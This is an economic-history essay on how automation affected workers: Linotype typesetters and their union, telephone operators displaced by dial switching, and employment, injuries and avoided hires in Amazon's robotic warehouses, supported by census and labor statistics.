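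The behavior of non-union offices is good evidence, but it doesn't show that the union was irrelevant. Barnett notes that the large union newspapers trained many operators whom smaller offices could then hire. Without the union's rule, some of those newspapers might have spent longer training other people.

The policy protected workers already in the trade partly at the expense of newcomers. From 1894, apprentices could work on the machines only in the last six weeks of their training, because the union wanted to reserve the new jobs for displaced compositors. In 1899 the union extended the period to three months, but only for practice, and employers could not use what the apprentices set until 1903. Employers also had less reason to take on apprentices, who had covered the cost of employing them by setting plain text, the work the Linotype did best. Women also lost ground, making up about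 15 percent of printers and compositors in 1900 but only about 5 percent of machine operators in 1904.

Not all of the typesetters already in the trade recovered, either. Most of the unemployed were older men who could not work the keyboard fast enough and had done little but set plain text. Some moved to small towns that had no Linotypes yet, and others left printing. A newspaper that employed 100 printers in both 1890 and 1900 could have employed largely different people in those two years.

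### Sixty years of stability

Barnett treated the introduction of the Linotype as complete in 1903. By then, he wrote, the craft had adjusted and "the future trend of events could be foreseen with some clearness". For more than half a century, the national figures were largely consistent with his view. The counts below come from the Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex*, which also lists detailed occupations.

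| Year | Compositors and typesetters | Per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 140,000 | 3.3 |
| 1930 | 184,000 | 3.8 |
| 1940 | 181,000 | 3.5 |
| 1950 | 182,000 | 3.1 |
| 1960 | 183,000 | 2.7 |
| 1970 | 163,000 | 2.0 |

The number of compositors hardly changed between 1930 and 1960, but the American workforce grew by about 40 percent, so their share of it shrank. The first clear fall in their number came in the 1960s, and it was larger than it appears in the table because the Bureau changed its definitions. On the 1970 definitions, the number of compositors fell 16 percent during the decade, from 193,000 to 163,000. The number of press operators rose from 85,000 to 160,000 over the same period. Americans were evidently not buying less printing, so the cause was probably a change in how printers set type.

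### Computers and the 1974 contract

The new method, photocomposition or "cold type", produced text as an image on photographic paper instead of casting it in hot metal, as Hill explains in a study of a newspaper that made the change. Workers pasted the paper strips onto a page, and a computer could control the typesetting. The New York Times first aimed to switch to computers in 1964, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019). It set its last Linotype page fourteen years later.

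The union caused much of the delay. TIME's *Newsmen v. Printers* reported that when the New York Post wanted to install a typesetting computer, the union's New York local demanded half of the savings in wages, and the Post gave up the computer. In 1965 the city's newspapers gave the union a veto over new automation. *Bogus!* takes its title from an older rule, under which a newspaper's own printers reset advertisements that had arrived already set in type, then melted down the result. Such rules kept people working on unneeded tasks, so the number of printers in these years was a poor guide to how much labor the technology required.

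The union's veto became less powerful once newspapers could publish without printers. The New York Times had tested this earlier, when it feared a strike. It hired 350 typists and other extra staff, at an estimated cost of $20,000 a week, and produced a trial edition of a few hundred copies, which TIME's *Manhattan Project* described. By May 1974 the technology was much better. When the local struck the Daily News, it found that the paper could print two million copies a day without the local's members.

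Two months later the union gave up its veto in return for job security. The eleven-year contract allowed the Times and the Daily News to automate completely. Members approved it by 1,009 votes to 41, according to TIME's *New York Goes Modern*. It guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The last issue of the Times set on Linotypes appeared on July 2, 1978.

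Similar guarantees elsewhere replaced possible mass layoffs with gradual departures. The American Postal Worker's *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003) describes the Washington Post, which had about 1,000 printers in 1974. The Post promised them lifetime jobs, then offered buyouts every two or three years. About 500 remained in October 1980, when the paper printed its last Linotype page, and by then they were cutting and pasting strips of film. The last of them accepted severance packages soon after a contract expired in late 2000. A study of layoffs at the Post would have found little sign of automation, and a count of its printers in 1980 would have included hundreds whose original work no longer existed.

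The guarantees did nothing for people who might have become printers later. Freeman (2021) writes in *Working-Class New York* that unions in several of the city's trades, including printing, had some success in protecting their members' jobs in the 1950s and 1960s, but less in preserving such jobs for the next generation.

### Why the old strategy failed

Membership in the Typographical Union fell by more than 60 percent, from about 120,000 at its peak in the late 1960s to about 45,000 in 1986, when the union merged with the Communications Workers of America. Membership is only a rough substitute for a count of typesetters, since it leaves out workers in non-union shops and includes some other trades, but the census figures above end in 1970, before most of the decline.

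Historians and participants disagree about whether the union could have prevented it. In *As the Ink Fades*, written with Brown, Michael Neuschatz blames the union's slowness as well as the technology. He set type in the early 1970s and was a union activist. The sociologist Michael Wallace argued in 1985 that American printing unions had reacted slowly and stayed divided by craft, while British unions had been more farsighted and kept control of typing text into computers.

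Eisen (1986), in *Union response to changes in printing technology*, replied that the Typographical Union had made great efforts to prepare its members and had opened a training center for the new equipment. He was research director of the Newspaper Guild, a union that represented reporters and other newspaper staff, so he was not a neutral judge, but his explanation of why the training failed is persuasive. A Linotype operator retyped what a reporter had already written. Once reporters wrote on computers, the system could turn their keystrokes into type without anyone retyping the story. Printers could learn to run a new machine, as they had in the 1890s, but the operator's job no longer existed.

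Events in Britain also supported Eisen's view. He wrote most of his reply in October 1985. The following February, Rupert Murdoch moved his British newspapers to a new plant and announced that he would no longer bargain with the printers' union. Most of his journalists crossed the picket lines. The British unions had been strong enough to delay the change but not to stop it.

### Work that moved to other occupations

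The census still counted reporters as reporters after they took over typesetters' keyboard work. Designers and office workers who began to lay out their own pages also kept their old titles. Before desktop publishing, as Bessen describes in his 2016 study of computers and occupations, a designer drew a page and sent it to typesetters, who assembled it and returned it. The designer then marked corrections and sent it back. With a computer, the designer could make each change directly and see the result. This reduced the number of typesetters and increased the number of graphic designers.

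Bessen, who developed desktop publishing software in the 1980s, recalls in Boston University School of Law's *Automation Doesn't Mean Automatic Unemployment* (2020) that many typesetters learned to use computers and became desktop publishers, but he doesn't estimate how many. Growth in the number of designers doesn't show this either, since young art school graduates may have filled the new design jobs while older typesetters retired early.

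Designers, editors and anyone with a word processor took over some of the typesetters' work, such as deciding where a headline goes. Other work, such as retyping a reporter's story, was no longer necessary. Both changes show up in an occupational count as lost typesetting jobs. The count cannot measure the hours an office manager now spends formatting a newsletter, because the census still counts that person as an office manager.

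The same problem would have distorted the figures for the 1890s if employers had succeeded in hiring typists to run the Linotype. The recorded number of compositors would have collapsed, even though just as many people were setting type. Because printers took the operators' jobs, the trade kept its name while nearly all of its daily work changed. A researcher would have to follow individuals from job to job to find out what happened to the workers. A few of the Washington Post's former printers, for example, were still at the paper in 2003, by then as members of the Newspaper Guild.

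## Telephone operators and mechanical switching

Telephone operators in the United States connected local calls by hand until machines took over the task, one city at a time, between 1919 and 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, traced thousands of women who worked as operators from one census to the next, so the evidence covers individual workers as well as totals. The number of operators nationally was still growing a decade after conversion began, but in a city that converted, the number of young women working as operators fell by at least half almost at once. Young women who reached working age there later seem to have been as likely to have jobs as those before them, but many of the women who were operators when their city converted were worse off ten years later.

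### Connecting calls by hand and by machine

In a manual system, every subscriber's line ran to a switchboard at a local exchange. A light showed that a caller was waiting, and an "A" operator asked whom the caller wanted. She usually passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection by plugging in a wire. At busy times an A operator might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour, and a B operator 800 to 1,000. The A operator also timed calls and wrote billing tickets.

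Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator, a competitor's wife, was redirecting his calls. In later versions of his system, callers turned a dial that sent electrical pulses to the exchange. The pulses moved a series of selectors that connected the call to the right telephone without an operator.

AT&T provided most American telephone service through regional companies known as the Bell System. It installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, thirty years after Strowger's invention. About 32 percent of Bell telephones were on dial service by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last local switchboard, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in June 1978.

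### Why AT&T waited

Strowger offered his switch to the Bell System but got no reply, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Bell's managers thought that operators gave more flexible and attentive service and that dialing pushed work onto the customer. AT&T also found no real savings when it tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s, and machines took more than another decade to match operators' speed and accuracy.

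*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) argues that AT&T needed more than better machines to replace its operators, because it had built the rest of its business around them. It also had to change telephone sets, directories, billing, emergency service and sometimes the exchange building. In large cities, a telephone number was made up of an exchange name and four digits, and callers had no way to dial the name. AT&T therefore assigned letters to the digits on the dial, so that callers could enter the first three letters of the exchange name.

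Feigenbaum and Gross express the argument in a simple model. Each of the company's activities, such as billing, depends on call switching. Let α/2 be the saving from automating either one, and β the saving from using methods that fit together. The cost of a unit of the activity is then

- 1 − β if both are manual,
- 1 − α/2 if the company automates only switching,
- 1 − α − β if it automates both.

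Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. Costs are then 0.85 with no automation, 0.90 with only switching automated, and 0.65 with everything automated. Automating switching alone would raise costs, even though the machine does that task more cheaply than an operator. Automating everything would cut costs by nearly a quarter, but the company would have to buy new equipment for every activity at once.

Census data offer some support for this account. After a city converted to mechanical switching, its telephone company employed fewer operators but more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers, so it had reorganized other work too. The census data don't show how many years of delay the reorganization caused, and nobody has measured the model's α and β, which are illustrative.

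The telephone network's growth eventually made manual switchboards too expensive to keep. A network of Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so a city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. As cities grew, calls had to pass through more operators, and AT&T's need for operators rose faster than its number of customers. In 1917 its engineers recommended mechanical switching for large cities with several exchanges, and predicted that it would reduce the number of operators there by 70 to 80 percent.

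Small towns had much less to gain, which helps explain why the change took another sixty years. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least begun to convert, compared with only 7 percent of those outside the largest 500. Santa Catalina, the last to convert, had about 2,000 residents at the time.

Weak competition does not seem to explain AT&T's slow move to automatic switching. The company was a regulated monopoly, but regulators let it raise its rates to cover new equipment, which gave it a reason to invest. Britain and Australia, where state postal organizations ran the telephones, were just as slow. Both opened their first automatic exchange in 1912, but Britain did not close its last manual exchange until 1976, and Australia until 1991.

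### National counts of operators

Feigenbaum and Gross counted operators in the complete census records from 1910 to 1940. The third column below is their totals multiplied by their percentages. It covers American-born white women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T mainly hired.

| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Of these, young American-born white women | Operators in other industries | Bell telephones on dial |
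|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 52,000 | 2,400 | – |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 92,000 | 5,700 | very few |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 108,000 | 22,800 | 32% |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 42,000 | 41,200 | 60% |

The number of operators in the telephone industry rose 35 percent during the first decade of conversion. Other sources put the 1930 figure higher. Historic New England's *Women's History Month 2025* (2025) gives an estimated 235,000 women, compared with about 205,000 operators of both sexes in the table, including those who ran private switchboards at hotels, hospitals and other businesses.

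The total number of operators could grow while machines were eliminating jobs because the number of telephones was also growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) estimated that dial service reduced job opportunities for operators by about two-thirds, and that about a third of American telephones were on dial service by the end of 1930. As a rough calculation, these figures imply that the country needed about 22 percent fewer operators than it would have with manual switchboards everywhere. A 28 percent increase in telephones would offset that reduction, and the number grew by 29 percent between 1922 and 1927 alone.

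According to census figures on the telephone industry, calls rose by 28 percent between 1922 and 1927 while the number of women employed per million calls fell by 9 percent, so women's employment rose by 17 percent. Between 1927 and 1937, calls rose by only 6 percent and the number of women per million calls fell by 21 percent, so women's employment fell by 16 percent. These figures include clerks and other women as well as operators. The Depression also held down calls in the second period, so the fall in employment can't be attributed to mechanical switching alone.

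The makeup of the workforce also changed more than the total shows. Between 1930 and 1940, the number of operators in the telephone industry fell by 16 percent, but the number of young American-born white women among them fell by about 60 percent. The number of other operators, mostly women over 25, rose from about 74,000 to 110,000. Machines took over local calls first. Long-distance calls, requests for information and emergencies still needed an operator, and companies preferred experienced women for that work.

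Operator employment grew again after 1940. According to ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article on an engineering history site, AT&T employed more than 350,000 operators at the peak in the late 1940s, almost thirty years after it began to replace them. That figure may not be strictly comparable with the census, but the difference is too large to come from definitions alone. Wartime limits on the use of copper had stopped new dial installations for several years, which probably contributed to the growth.

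### Cities before and after conversion

To measure the effect of the machines themselves, Feigenbaum and Gross needed to know when each city converted. AT&T had no complete list, so the researchers combined a company record of larger cities with reports from a search of more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Their main analysis covers 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had converted by 1940. Smaller cities usually converted all at once, while larger cities converted one exchange at a time. Preparation took two or three years, and workers then disconnected the switchboard and connected the machines in a few minutes.

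They compared young women in each city before and after its conversion with young women in cities of similar size that had not converted. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its switchboards until March 1939. Lowell's 1930 census figures therefore give some idea of what Lawrence's would have been if it had not converted.

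After cities converted to mechanical switching, the number of young American-born white women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. The fall was permanent, and it was already visible in cities that had converted less than two years before a census. The number of young operators in these cities had been growing before conversion, so the fall can't have been part of an earlier decline.

The second paper's estimates are smaller. They are reported in logarithms and imply a fall of about 41 percent for women operators under 26 and 28 percent for older ones. In that paper, Feigenbaum and Gross defined the group a little differently and averaged over all the years after the change to mechanical switching. The direction and speed of the fall are well established, but its exact size is less certain.

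Converting a city's telephone exchanges to mechanical switching eliminated nearly 2 percent of the jobs held by young women there. That figure understates how many women were affected, because few operators stayed long and many of the young women who came after them lost the chance at a common first job. Turnover was up to 40 percent a year, according to internal AT&T memos, and nearly 14 percent of American-born white women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point between 1910 and 1940.

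### Young women who entered work later

Entry-level hiring of operators fell sharply in these cities, and researchers now look for the same pattern in jobs exposed to AI. Feigenbaum and Gross found that conversion reduced the share of young women who worked as operators by 0.66 percentage points. It did not reduce the share who had any job, which rose by an estimated 0.03 points. Young women also did not become more likely to stay in school or marry.

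The 95 percent confidence interval for the employment estimate runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9, which is wide enough to include a loss as large as all the missing operator jobs. Later cohorts most likely found other work, but the estimate alone does not rule out that many didn't.

The jobs that young women took instead make a recovery more plausible. Among those who were working, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists, stenographers and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Some shares had to rise when the operators' share fell, because they add up to 100 percent. But if young women had spread across occupations in proportion to each occupation's size, restaurant work would have gained less than 0.1 points. The growth was concentrated in particular jobs, so employers must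 have been hiring for them.

Women in their early twenties often went into secretarial work, which paid about as much as switchboard work. Teenagers more often went into restaurant work, which paid less.

Growing demand, which had helped printers after the Linotype, doesn't explain the new jobs. Telephone companies usually raised their rates when they converted a city to dialing, and dialing saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Wages did not clearly fall, as they might have if too many women had been competing for the remaining jobs. But the data are too rough to rule out a 10 percent change.

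Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new uses for women whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the extra secretarial work was in local industries that had not previously employed such workers. For instance, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients, and "medical stenographer" became a job title in this period. These jobs were new to the industry and city, though typing itself was not new. Feigenbaum and Gross reached this explanation partly by ruling out alternatives, and they found no similar pattern for waitresses.

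The recovery also depended on the local economy. It was weaker in manufacturing cities, perhaps because factories there mainly employed men and created less office work for young women. In the cities hit hardest early in the Depression, young women's employment fell after conversion, with worse outcomes where the local slump was deeper. The average for all cities therefore doesn't show that in some places the lost jobs were not replaced.

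### The operators who lost their jobs

A count of young women in a city can't show what happened to the operators already working there, since by the next census most had moved into an older age group. Individual operators are hard to follow because researchers usually match census records by name, and most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of Daisy Fay in *The Great Gatsby*, who would appear in the 1930 census as Daisy Buchanan.

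To follow women whose names had changed, the researchers used FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach historical records to their relatives. If a user had attached both the 1920 and the 1930 census records to the same woman, the researchers could link the two. They found about a third of the operators on the site, and about half of those had a record from the next census. This left 27,473 operators, roughly one in six of the original group.

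They then matched operators with other working women from the same neighborhood who were of similar age and the same race, marital status and family background. This let them compare the gap between operators and their neighbors in cities that converted with the same gap in cities that did not. They needed this comparison because many women in this period left work within a few years anyway. Only 41 percent of the women in the sample had jobs ten years later.

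The table gives the estimated effects of conversion after ten years, by the operator's age at the start.

| Outcome | All ages | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | −8.1 points | −5.0 | −8.3 | −12.0 |
| Working at all | −3.6 points | −2.8 | −3.2 | −7.5 |
| In the same occupation and industry, if working | −10.7 points | −12.6 | −15.6 | −8.5 |
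| Typical pay of occupation, if working | −5% | −6% | −6% | −3% |

Older operators, who were the most likely to have made a career of the job, suffered the largest loss of employment. More than half of the older operators displaced by conversion had stopped working altogether. The effects on younger women's chances of having a job are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, as are the last two results for the oldest group. The pay figures compare women's typical earnings in each occupation in 1940, so they do not capture pay cuts within an occupation.

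Few former operators moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to switchboards elsewhere. Conversion to mechanical switching raised an operator's chance of working at a private switchboard ten years later by less than half a percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, even though the number of operators outside the telephone industry nearly doubled in the 1930s.

The sample may include too few women who never had children, because they have no descendants to add them to a family tree. These women were probably more likely to have stayed at work. Feigenbaum and Gross gave extra weight to the kinds of women who were harder to trace, but they could use only characteristics recorded at the start, before anyone knew who would later have children. If the sample has too few career operators, the estimated average losses may be too small.

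In printing, the union had tried to reserve the new jobs for incumbents, which put entrants at some disadvantage. Telephone operators had no comparable claim on the new jobs, most of which were for male technicians. Young women looking for a first job could train as typists instead, but a woman with ten years at a switchboard had skills that few other employers needed. The city's entrants adjusted well while its incumbents suffered lasting harm, so a study of only one group would have been misleading.

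### What contemporaries saw

Local newspapers reported conversions as they happened, often giving the number of operators who would lose their jobs. In 1933 Ethel Best of the Women's Bureau, part of the US Department of Labor, published *The Change from Manual to Dial Operation in the Telephone Industry*, which included surveys of displaced operators in two cities. Feigenbaum and Gross report her finding that 18 of 78 women were working for the telephone company again a year later, some at exchanges in other cities. Another 33 had found jobs elsewhere, including ten in shops, eight in offices, seven at private switchboards and four in factories.

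The other 27 women, about a third, were in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and earned less than before. Best noted that there were enough of these women "to be of public interest", so telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find them jobs.

Her survey recorded hardship that a national count would have missed, and the later research largely confirms it. But she had no comparison group, and with turnover as high as 40 percent, some of the 78 would have left the telephone company within the year anyway. She also could not tell after one year whether the lower pay would last, and she could not learn from women who had lost their jobs what would happen to girls still at school.

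An exchange needed a full staff until it converted, so companies could not avoid layoffs simply by leaving vacancies unfilled. If 40 percent of operators left each year and nobody replaced them, the staff would shrink by 64 percent in two years, which was about the reduction needed after conversion. Companies therefore hired temporary operators for the last months before conversion, which would have spared some permanent staff, though clearly not all of them.

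In 1932, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that dial service removed about two-thirds of operators' job opportunities, which is within the range that Feigenbaum and Gross later found for young women. People at the time could measure the effect of a conversion to dial quite well, but they were much worse at predicting national employment because it also depended on how fast the machines spread and how many calls people made.

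Forecasts of operator employment erred in both directions. In 1930 an AT&T memo warned that if the company kept growing at its current rate, it would soon need most of the young women in American cities as operators. Instead, the number of young operators fell by more than half within ten years. In 1940 Rose Sullivan testified to a congressional committee that telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" in a few years. Operator employment had not yet peaked, and AT&T did not finish converting its exchanges until 1978.

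## Warehouse workers and robots

Employment in American warehouses more than doubled in the decade after Amazon began to automate its warehouses. Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a maker of mobile robots, in 2012, according to Robotics 24/7's *How Amazon Robotics Helps Fill Orders, Create Jobs*. It received its millionth robot in June 2025, according to BTW Media. Warehouse employment has fallen slightly since 2022, and according to internal plans leaked in 2025, Amazon aims to avoid hiring hundreds of thousands of people it would otherwise need. Unlike the conversion of a city's telephone exchange, the arrival of warehouse robots has no single date, and people still do much of the work by hand.

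### Carrying, sorting and picking

In a warehouse that fills online orders, workers stow incoming goods on shelves, and pickers later collect the items for each order. Other workers pack the items, sort the packages by destination and load them onto trucks.

Pickers in an ordinary warehouse spend much of the day walking, and Kiva's robots removed most of that walking. A low, wheeled robot drives under a tall set of shelves called a pod, lifts it, and carries it to a picker at a fixed station. The picker takes out the item, the robot carries the pod away, and another robot brings the next one.

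Amazon later automated much of what happens after packing. At its warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, robots move packages out of the building with little human help. The site uses about 1,000 robots and still employs around 2,000 people, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon Aims to Replace 600,000 Future Hires With Robots*.

Picking is harder to automate because a machine has to recognize and grip thousands of different objects. Amazon's newer Vulcan robot picks items from pods using an arm with a camera and a suction cup. In October 2025 Amazon also announced Blue Jay, a set of robotic arms that could pick, stow and consolidate about 75 percent of the types of items the company stores. Amazon had developed it in just over a year, while earlier systems took three or more. But according to a February 2026 note added to the announcement (Greenawalt 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*),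 Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations, though it is keeping the underlying technology.

Robots also create some work, such as maintenance, monitoring the floor and handling items that a machine has dropped or can't identify. Business Insider visited an Amazon warehouse with hundreds of robots in Tracy, California, and found more of these tasks there. In *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*, a Swedish account of the visit, Stenlund (2026) wrote that the robots had not yet made Amazon's staff redundant.

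Robots help with nearly 75 percent of Amazon's deliveries, according to Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots*. That figure is a poor measure of how much labor robots save, because a delivery counts the same whether a robot helped at one step or five.

### Warehouse jobs since 2000

The annual figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Transportation and Warehousing*. The 2024 and 2025 figures are calculated from a bureau index of the same series, which includes later revisions. The last figure is preliminary and comes from the monthly payroll survey in the bureau's *Warehousing and Storage*. That survey leaves out the self-employed, so it differs slightly from the annual series.

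| Date | Jobs in warehousing and storage | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 524,000 | – |
| 2008 | 686,000 | – |
| 2010 | 647,000 | – |
| 2012 | 695,000 | buys Kiva |
| 2015 | 843,000 | – |
| 2018 | 1,143,000 | fewer than 400,000 US employees |
| 2019 | 1,239,000 | – |
| 2020 | 1,418,000 | – |
| 2021 | 1,706,000 | – |
| 2022 | 1,915,000 | – |
| 2023 | 1,845,000 | – |
| 2024 | 1,876,000 | – |
| 2025 | 1,886,000 | 1 million robots, 1.1 to 1.2 million US employees |
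| November 2026 | 1,836,000 | – |

The robot count is worldwide, and Amazon's employee count includes office staff. ETCentric's *Amazon Deploys Millionth Factory Robot, Workforce Shrinks* gives 1.1 million American employees in mid-2025, out of 1.56 million worldwide. In October 2025, The New York Times put the American number at almost 1.2 million, more than triple the 2018 level.

Warehouse employment grew by about 2.4 percent a year between 2000 and 2012, and by nearly 11 percent a year over the next ten years. If the earlier rate had continued, warehouses would have had about 880,000 jobs in 2022, a million fewer than they actually had. Someone who treated 2012 as the start of automation could have credited robots with the extra million jobs.

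### The growth of online shopping

Online shopping explains the boom much better. Customers in a shop collect their own goods, but when they order online, a warehouse has to employ someone to collect the goods for them. Warehouses would therefore have needed more workers even if Americans had bought no more goods in total.

A 2019 study from the University of Illinois at Chicago found that online shopping was driving both growth in warehouse jobs and the new technology, according to Refrigerated & Frozen Foods. Warehouses had to pick many small orders quickly, so they hired more people and looked for machines to speed up the work. Jobs and robots could therefore increase together even if robots reduced the number of workers needed per order. Robots may also have added to demand by making fast delivery cheaper, but none of these figures separates that effect from people's growing preference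 for shopping online.

Some of the new warehouse work probably replaced work in shops. The Economic Policy Institute studied counties where Amazon had opened a warehouse. Two years after the opening, warehouse employment was about 30 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, but the institute found no broad gain in the county's employment. The loss of shop jobs could explain that result, but so could the warehouse hiring people away from other local employers. Warehousing is also a small part of most counties' employment, so a real gain could be hard to detect in the total.

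According to Flood (2019), the Chicago researchers expected automation to make warehouse jobs worse, but not to cause extensive unemployment over the next decade. Warehouse employment then rose by 55 percent in three years, largely because of an unforeseen pandemic, so their prediction about unemployment has held so far for reasons that had little to do with robots.

### Pace and injuries in robotic warehouses

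Isolating the effect of robots on employment would require comparing similar warehouses, with and without robots, that fill the same number of orders. BTW Media notes that independent comparisons of production at such warehouses are scarce. The best available research compares injuries instead, which is relevant to the other half of the Chicago prediction.

Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran analyzed injuries at more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Robotic warehouses had 40 percent fewer severe injuries than traditional ones but 77 percent more non-severe injuries. Severe injuries were those that made people miss work, such as broken bones, while non-severe injuries, such as sprains, often led to lighter duties instead. The increase in non-severe injuries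 was especially sharp around the winter holidays and Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale.

The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Workers at robotic sites found the job less physically exhausting, but some had to pick items two or three times as fast as workers elsewhere, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025). At that pace, a warehouse that needed 300 pickers would need 100 to 150 to fill the same orders. These are workers' accounts of the most demanding cases, so the average reduction in pickers may be much smaller.

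Other comparisons have found robotic sites more dangerous. OnLabor, a labor law blog, reports that Amazon's robotic warehouses had a 54 percent higher rate of serious injuries than its other warehouses in 2019. The two findings are compatible if "serious" included injuries that put people on lighter duties, which Burtch and colleagues counted as non-severe. In American warehousing in 2025, 1.4 injuries per 100 full-time workers led to days off work and 2.5 led to restricted duties or a transfer. If the first rate fell by 40 percent and the second rose by 77 percent, the combined rate would rise by about 35 percent.

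All of these comparisons are observational, since Amazon chose which sites to automate. Comparing warehouses within Amazon at least avoids the differences between companies. *Failure To Deliver* (2025), a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon in 2024 and 3.0 at other warehouses. But robots are only one of the differences between Amazon and its competitors. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), based on two years of research with Amazon workers, describes cameras, scanners and sensors that measure each worker's productivity. Managers can use them to demand a faster pace with or without robots.

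### Employment after the pandemic boom

Warehouse employment peaked at 1,939,300 in March 2022, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *August 2026 U.S. Transportation Sector Unemployment* (2026). By November 2026 it was 5.3 percent lower.

Early estimates overstated the decline. Maritime Professional's *NOV '24 US Transport Unemployment Up Again, now above Pre-Pandemic benchmark* reported the first figure for November 2024 as 1,772,200, nearly 9 percent below the peak. A year later, figures from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics implied that the number had been about 1,844,000, or 5 percent below the peak. The revision removed more than 40 percent of the apparent loss.

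Warehouses lost jobs because their output fell. According to official productivity figures, warehousing output fell by about 2.8 percent between 2022 and 2025. Output per hour also fell, by about 1.4 percent, so warehouses were using slightly more labor for each unit. If robots had caused the job losses, output per hour should have risen.

The previous year's figures are consistent with an end to the boom. In 2022 output fell by 1.2 percent while labor input rose by 11.4 percent, so output per hour fell by 10.9 percent. Warehouses were still adding workers after demand had stopped growing. Eleven years after Amazon bought Kiva, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, still saw too little automation in the industry and called for more robots in *Why Policymakers Should Support Robotic Automation to Solve the Productivity Crunch* (2023).

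Warehouse output is hard to measure because a warehouse that serves its own parent company doesn't sell its services at a market price. The growth of online shopping could also lower measured productivity even as robots made each kind of task faster, because picking one toothbrush takes far more labor per item than moving a full pallet of them. And the industry average includes many companies with few robots. Amazon employed 39 percent of American warehouse workers in 2024, according to the Strategic Organizing Center, so its productivity could rise while the industry's fell.

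Some figures suggest that Amazon's did. CRE Daily's *Warehouse Automation Driving Amazon’s Robotic Workforce* reports that Amazon now ships about 3,870 packages a year per employee, compared with 175 a decade ago. Automation can't explain most of that increase. The earlier figure is about one package per employee every two days, which is too low for a large online retailer in 2015, so it probably leaves out packages that outside carriers delivered. The same article puts Amazon's average staff per site at 670, the lowest in 16 years. Newer buildings with more robots may need fewer people, but opening many small delivery depots would also lower the average.

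### The hires Amazon plans to avoid

In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal documents from Amazon's automation team. The team expected robots to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 Americans it would otherwise need by 2027. This would save about 30 cents on each item (Nusca, 2025, *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*). The team's eventual goal was to automate 75 percent of operations. Executives had told the board in 2024 that automation could let Amazon sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to its American workforce (Prosper Show, 2025, *NY Times Reveals Amazon Automation Plans*). Amazon would then have avoided about 600,000 hires by 2033.

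An avoided hire is a job that an employer would have created without the machine. If the plan works, Amazon's headcount will stay the same, so neither that number nor layoff figures will show the jobs that new workers missed out on.

The size of such a loss depends on how many people Amazon would have employed without the new robots. If Amazon doubled its sales and needed the same labor per item, its workforce would have to double from 1.2 million to 2.4 million, so keeping it at 1.2 million would avoid 1.2 million hires. The team's figure of 600,000 implies that Amazon would have needed only about 1.8 million people without the new robots. The team may have assumed that other improvements would save labor, or that office staff would not grow with sales. Either assumption is reasonable, but the choice changes the estimate of lost jobs by hundreds of thousands.

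The plan is also ambitious. Doubling sales over nine years with a constant workforce requires sales per worker to grow about 8 percent a year. Output per hour in American warehousing grew 1.3 percent in 2025, the first increase in four years.

Amazon replied that the documents did not represent its whole hiring strategy. Its chief roboticist, Tye Brady, had argued earlier in 2025 that robots would replace tasks and free employees for higher-level work. Fortune (2025) later asked a man at Amazon whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees might have fewer as robots did more of the work. He insisted that the warehouse would have at least as many, because robots would let it process more orders, which would mean more errors for people to fix.

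That answer could be right even if Amazon avoids the hires. Suppose robots let a warehouse with 1,000 employees fill twice as many orders. Amazon could then keep all of them and still not need a second warehouse with another 1,000. It could also reduce the staff at an existing site without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. Amazon's staff turnover is twice the industry average, according to a figure Quartz attributes to the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group.

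A year after the leak, Amazon announced plans to hire more than 300,000 people for the 2026 holidays, a record and 20 percent more than in 2025 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires*). It had hired at least 250,000 in each of the previous three years (CBS News, *Amazon says it plans to hire 250,000 seasonal workers*). The increase shows that Amazon still needs many people at its busiest time. But most seasonal workers are temporary, so seasonal hiring could reach a record even if the permanent workforce had stopped growing.

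### A demand boom and an unfinished automation

The fall in warehouse employment since 2022 looks like the end of a demand boom. The fall has been small, and it began when output stopped growing. Output per hour has not risen as it should have if machines were replacing workers across the industry. Employment in 2025 was still about 50 percent higher than in 2019.

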